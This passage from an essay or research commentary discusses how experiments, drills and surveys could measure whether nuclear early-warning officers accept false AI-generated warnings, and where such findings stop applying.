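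Even if none of the 60 crews accepted the false report, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 5 percent, which would be alarming in a nuclear warning centre. The crews would also have to know that it was a drill, because officers who believed missiles were coming might set off a real alert. The study would therefore include procedure and teamwork but little of the fear of a real attack.

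To test how far questionnaires can be trusted, the researchers could follow Forster and Neugebauer's design and ask the same officers, some months after the drill, to judge a written version of the false warning disguised among other scenarios. If the AI changed their written answers about as much as it changed their reports at the console, there would be more reason to trust surveys of the many officers who can't take part in a year-long study. If it did not, the surveys would be a poor guide even to a drill, let alone a war.

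Researchers could also say more clearly whose decision they are trying to predict. Findley and colleagues examined more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65 percent mentioned external validity, directly or indirectly, but only a few discussed it in a dedicated section. An experiment on AI warnings could be about the officer who reads the sensors, the commander who briefs the president or the president who gives the order, and a finding about the officer may not apply to the president.

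Real events could provide a benchmark for the officers' simulated choices, as the referendums did in Switzerland. Warning crews can watch real missile tests and space launches. If their software recorded each officer's assessment before and after the AI's appeared, researchers could measure how much officers rely on the AI in their actual work and compare that with how the same officers behave in drills and surveys. There is no similar benchmark for presidents, because they don't routinely make real decisions about nuclear strikes.
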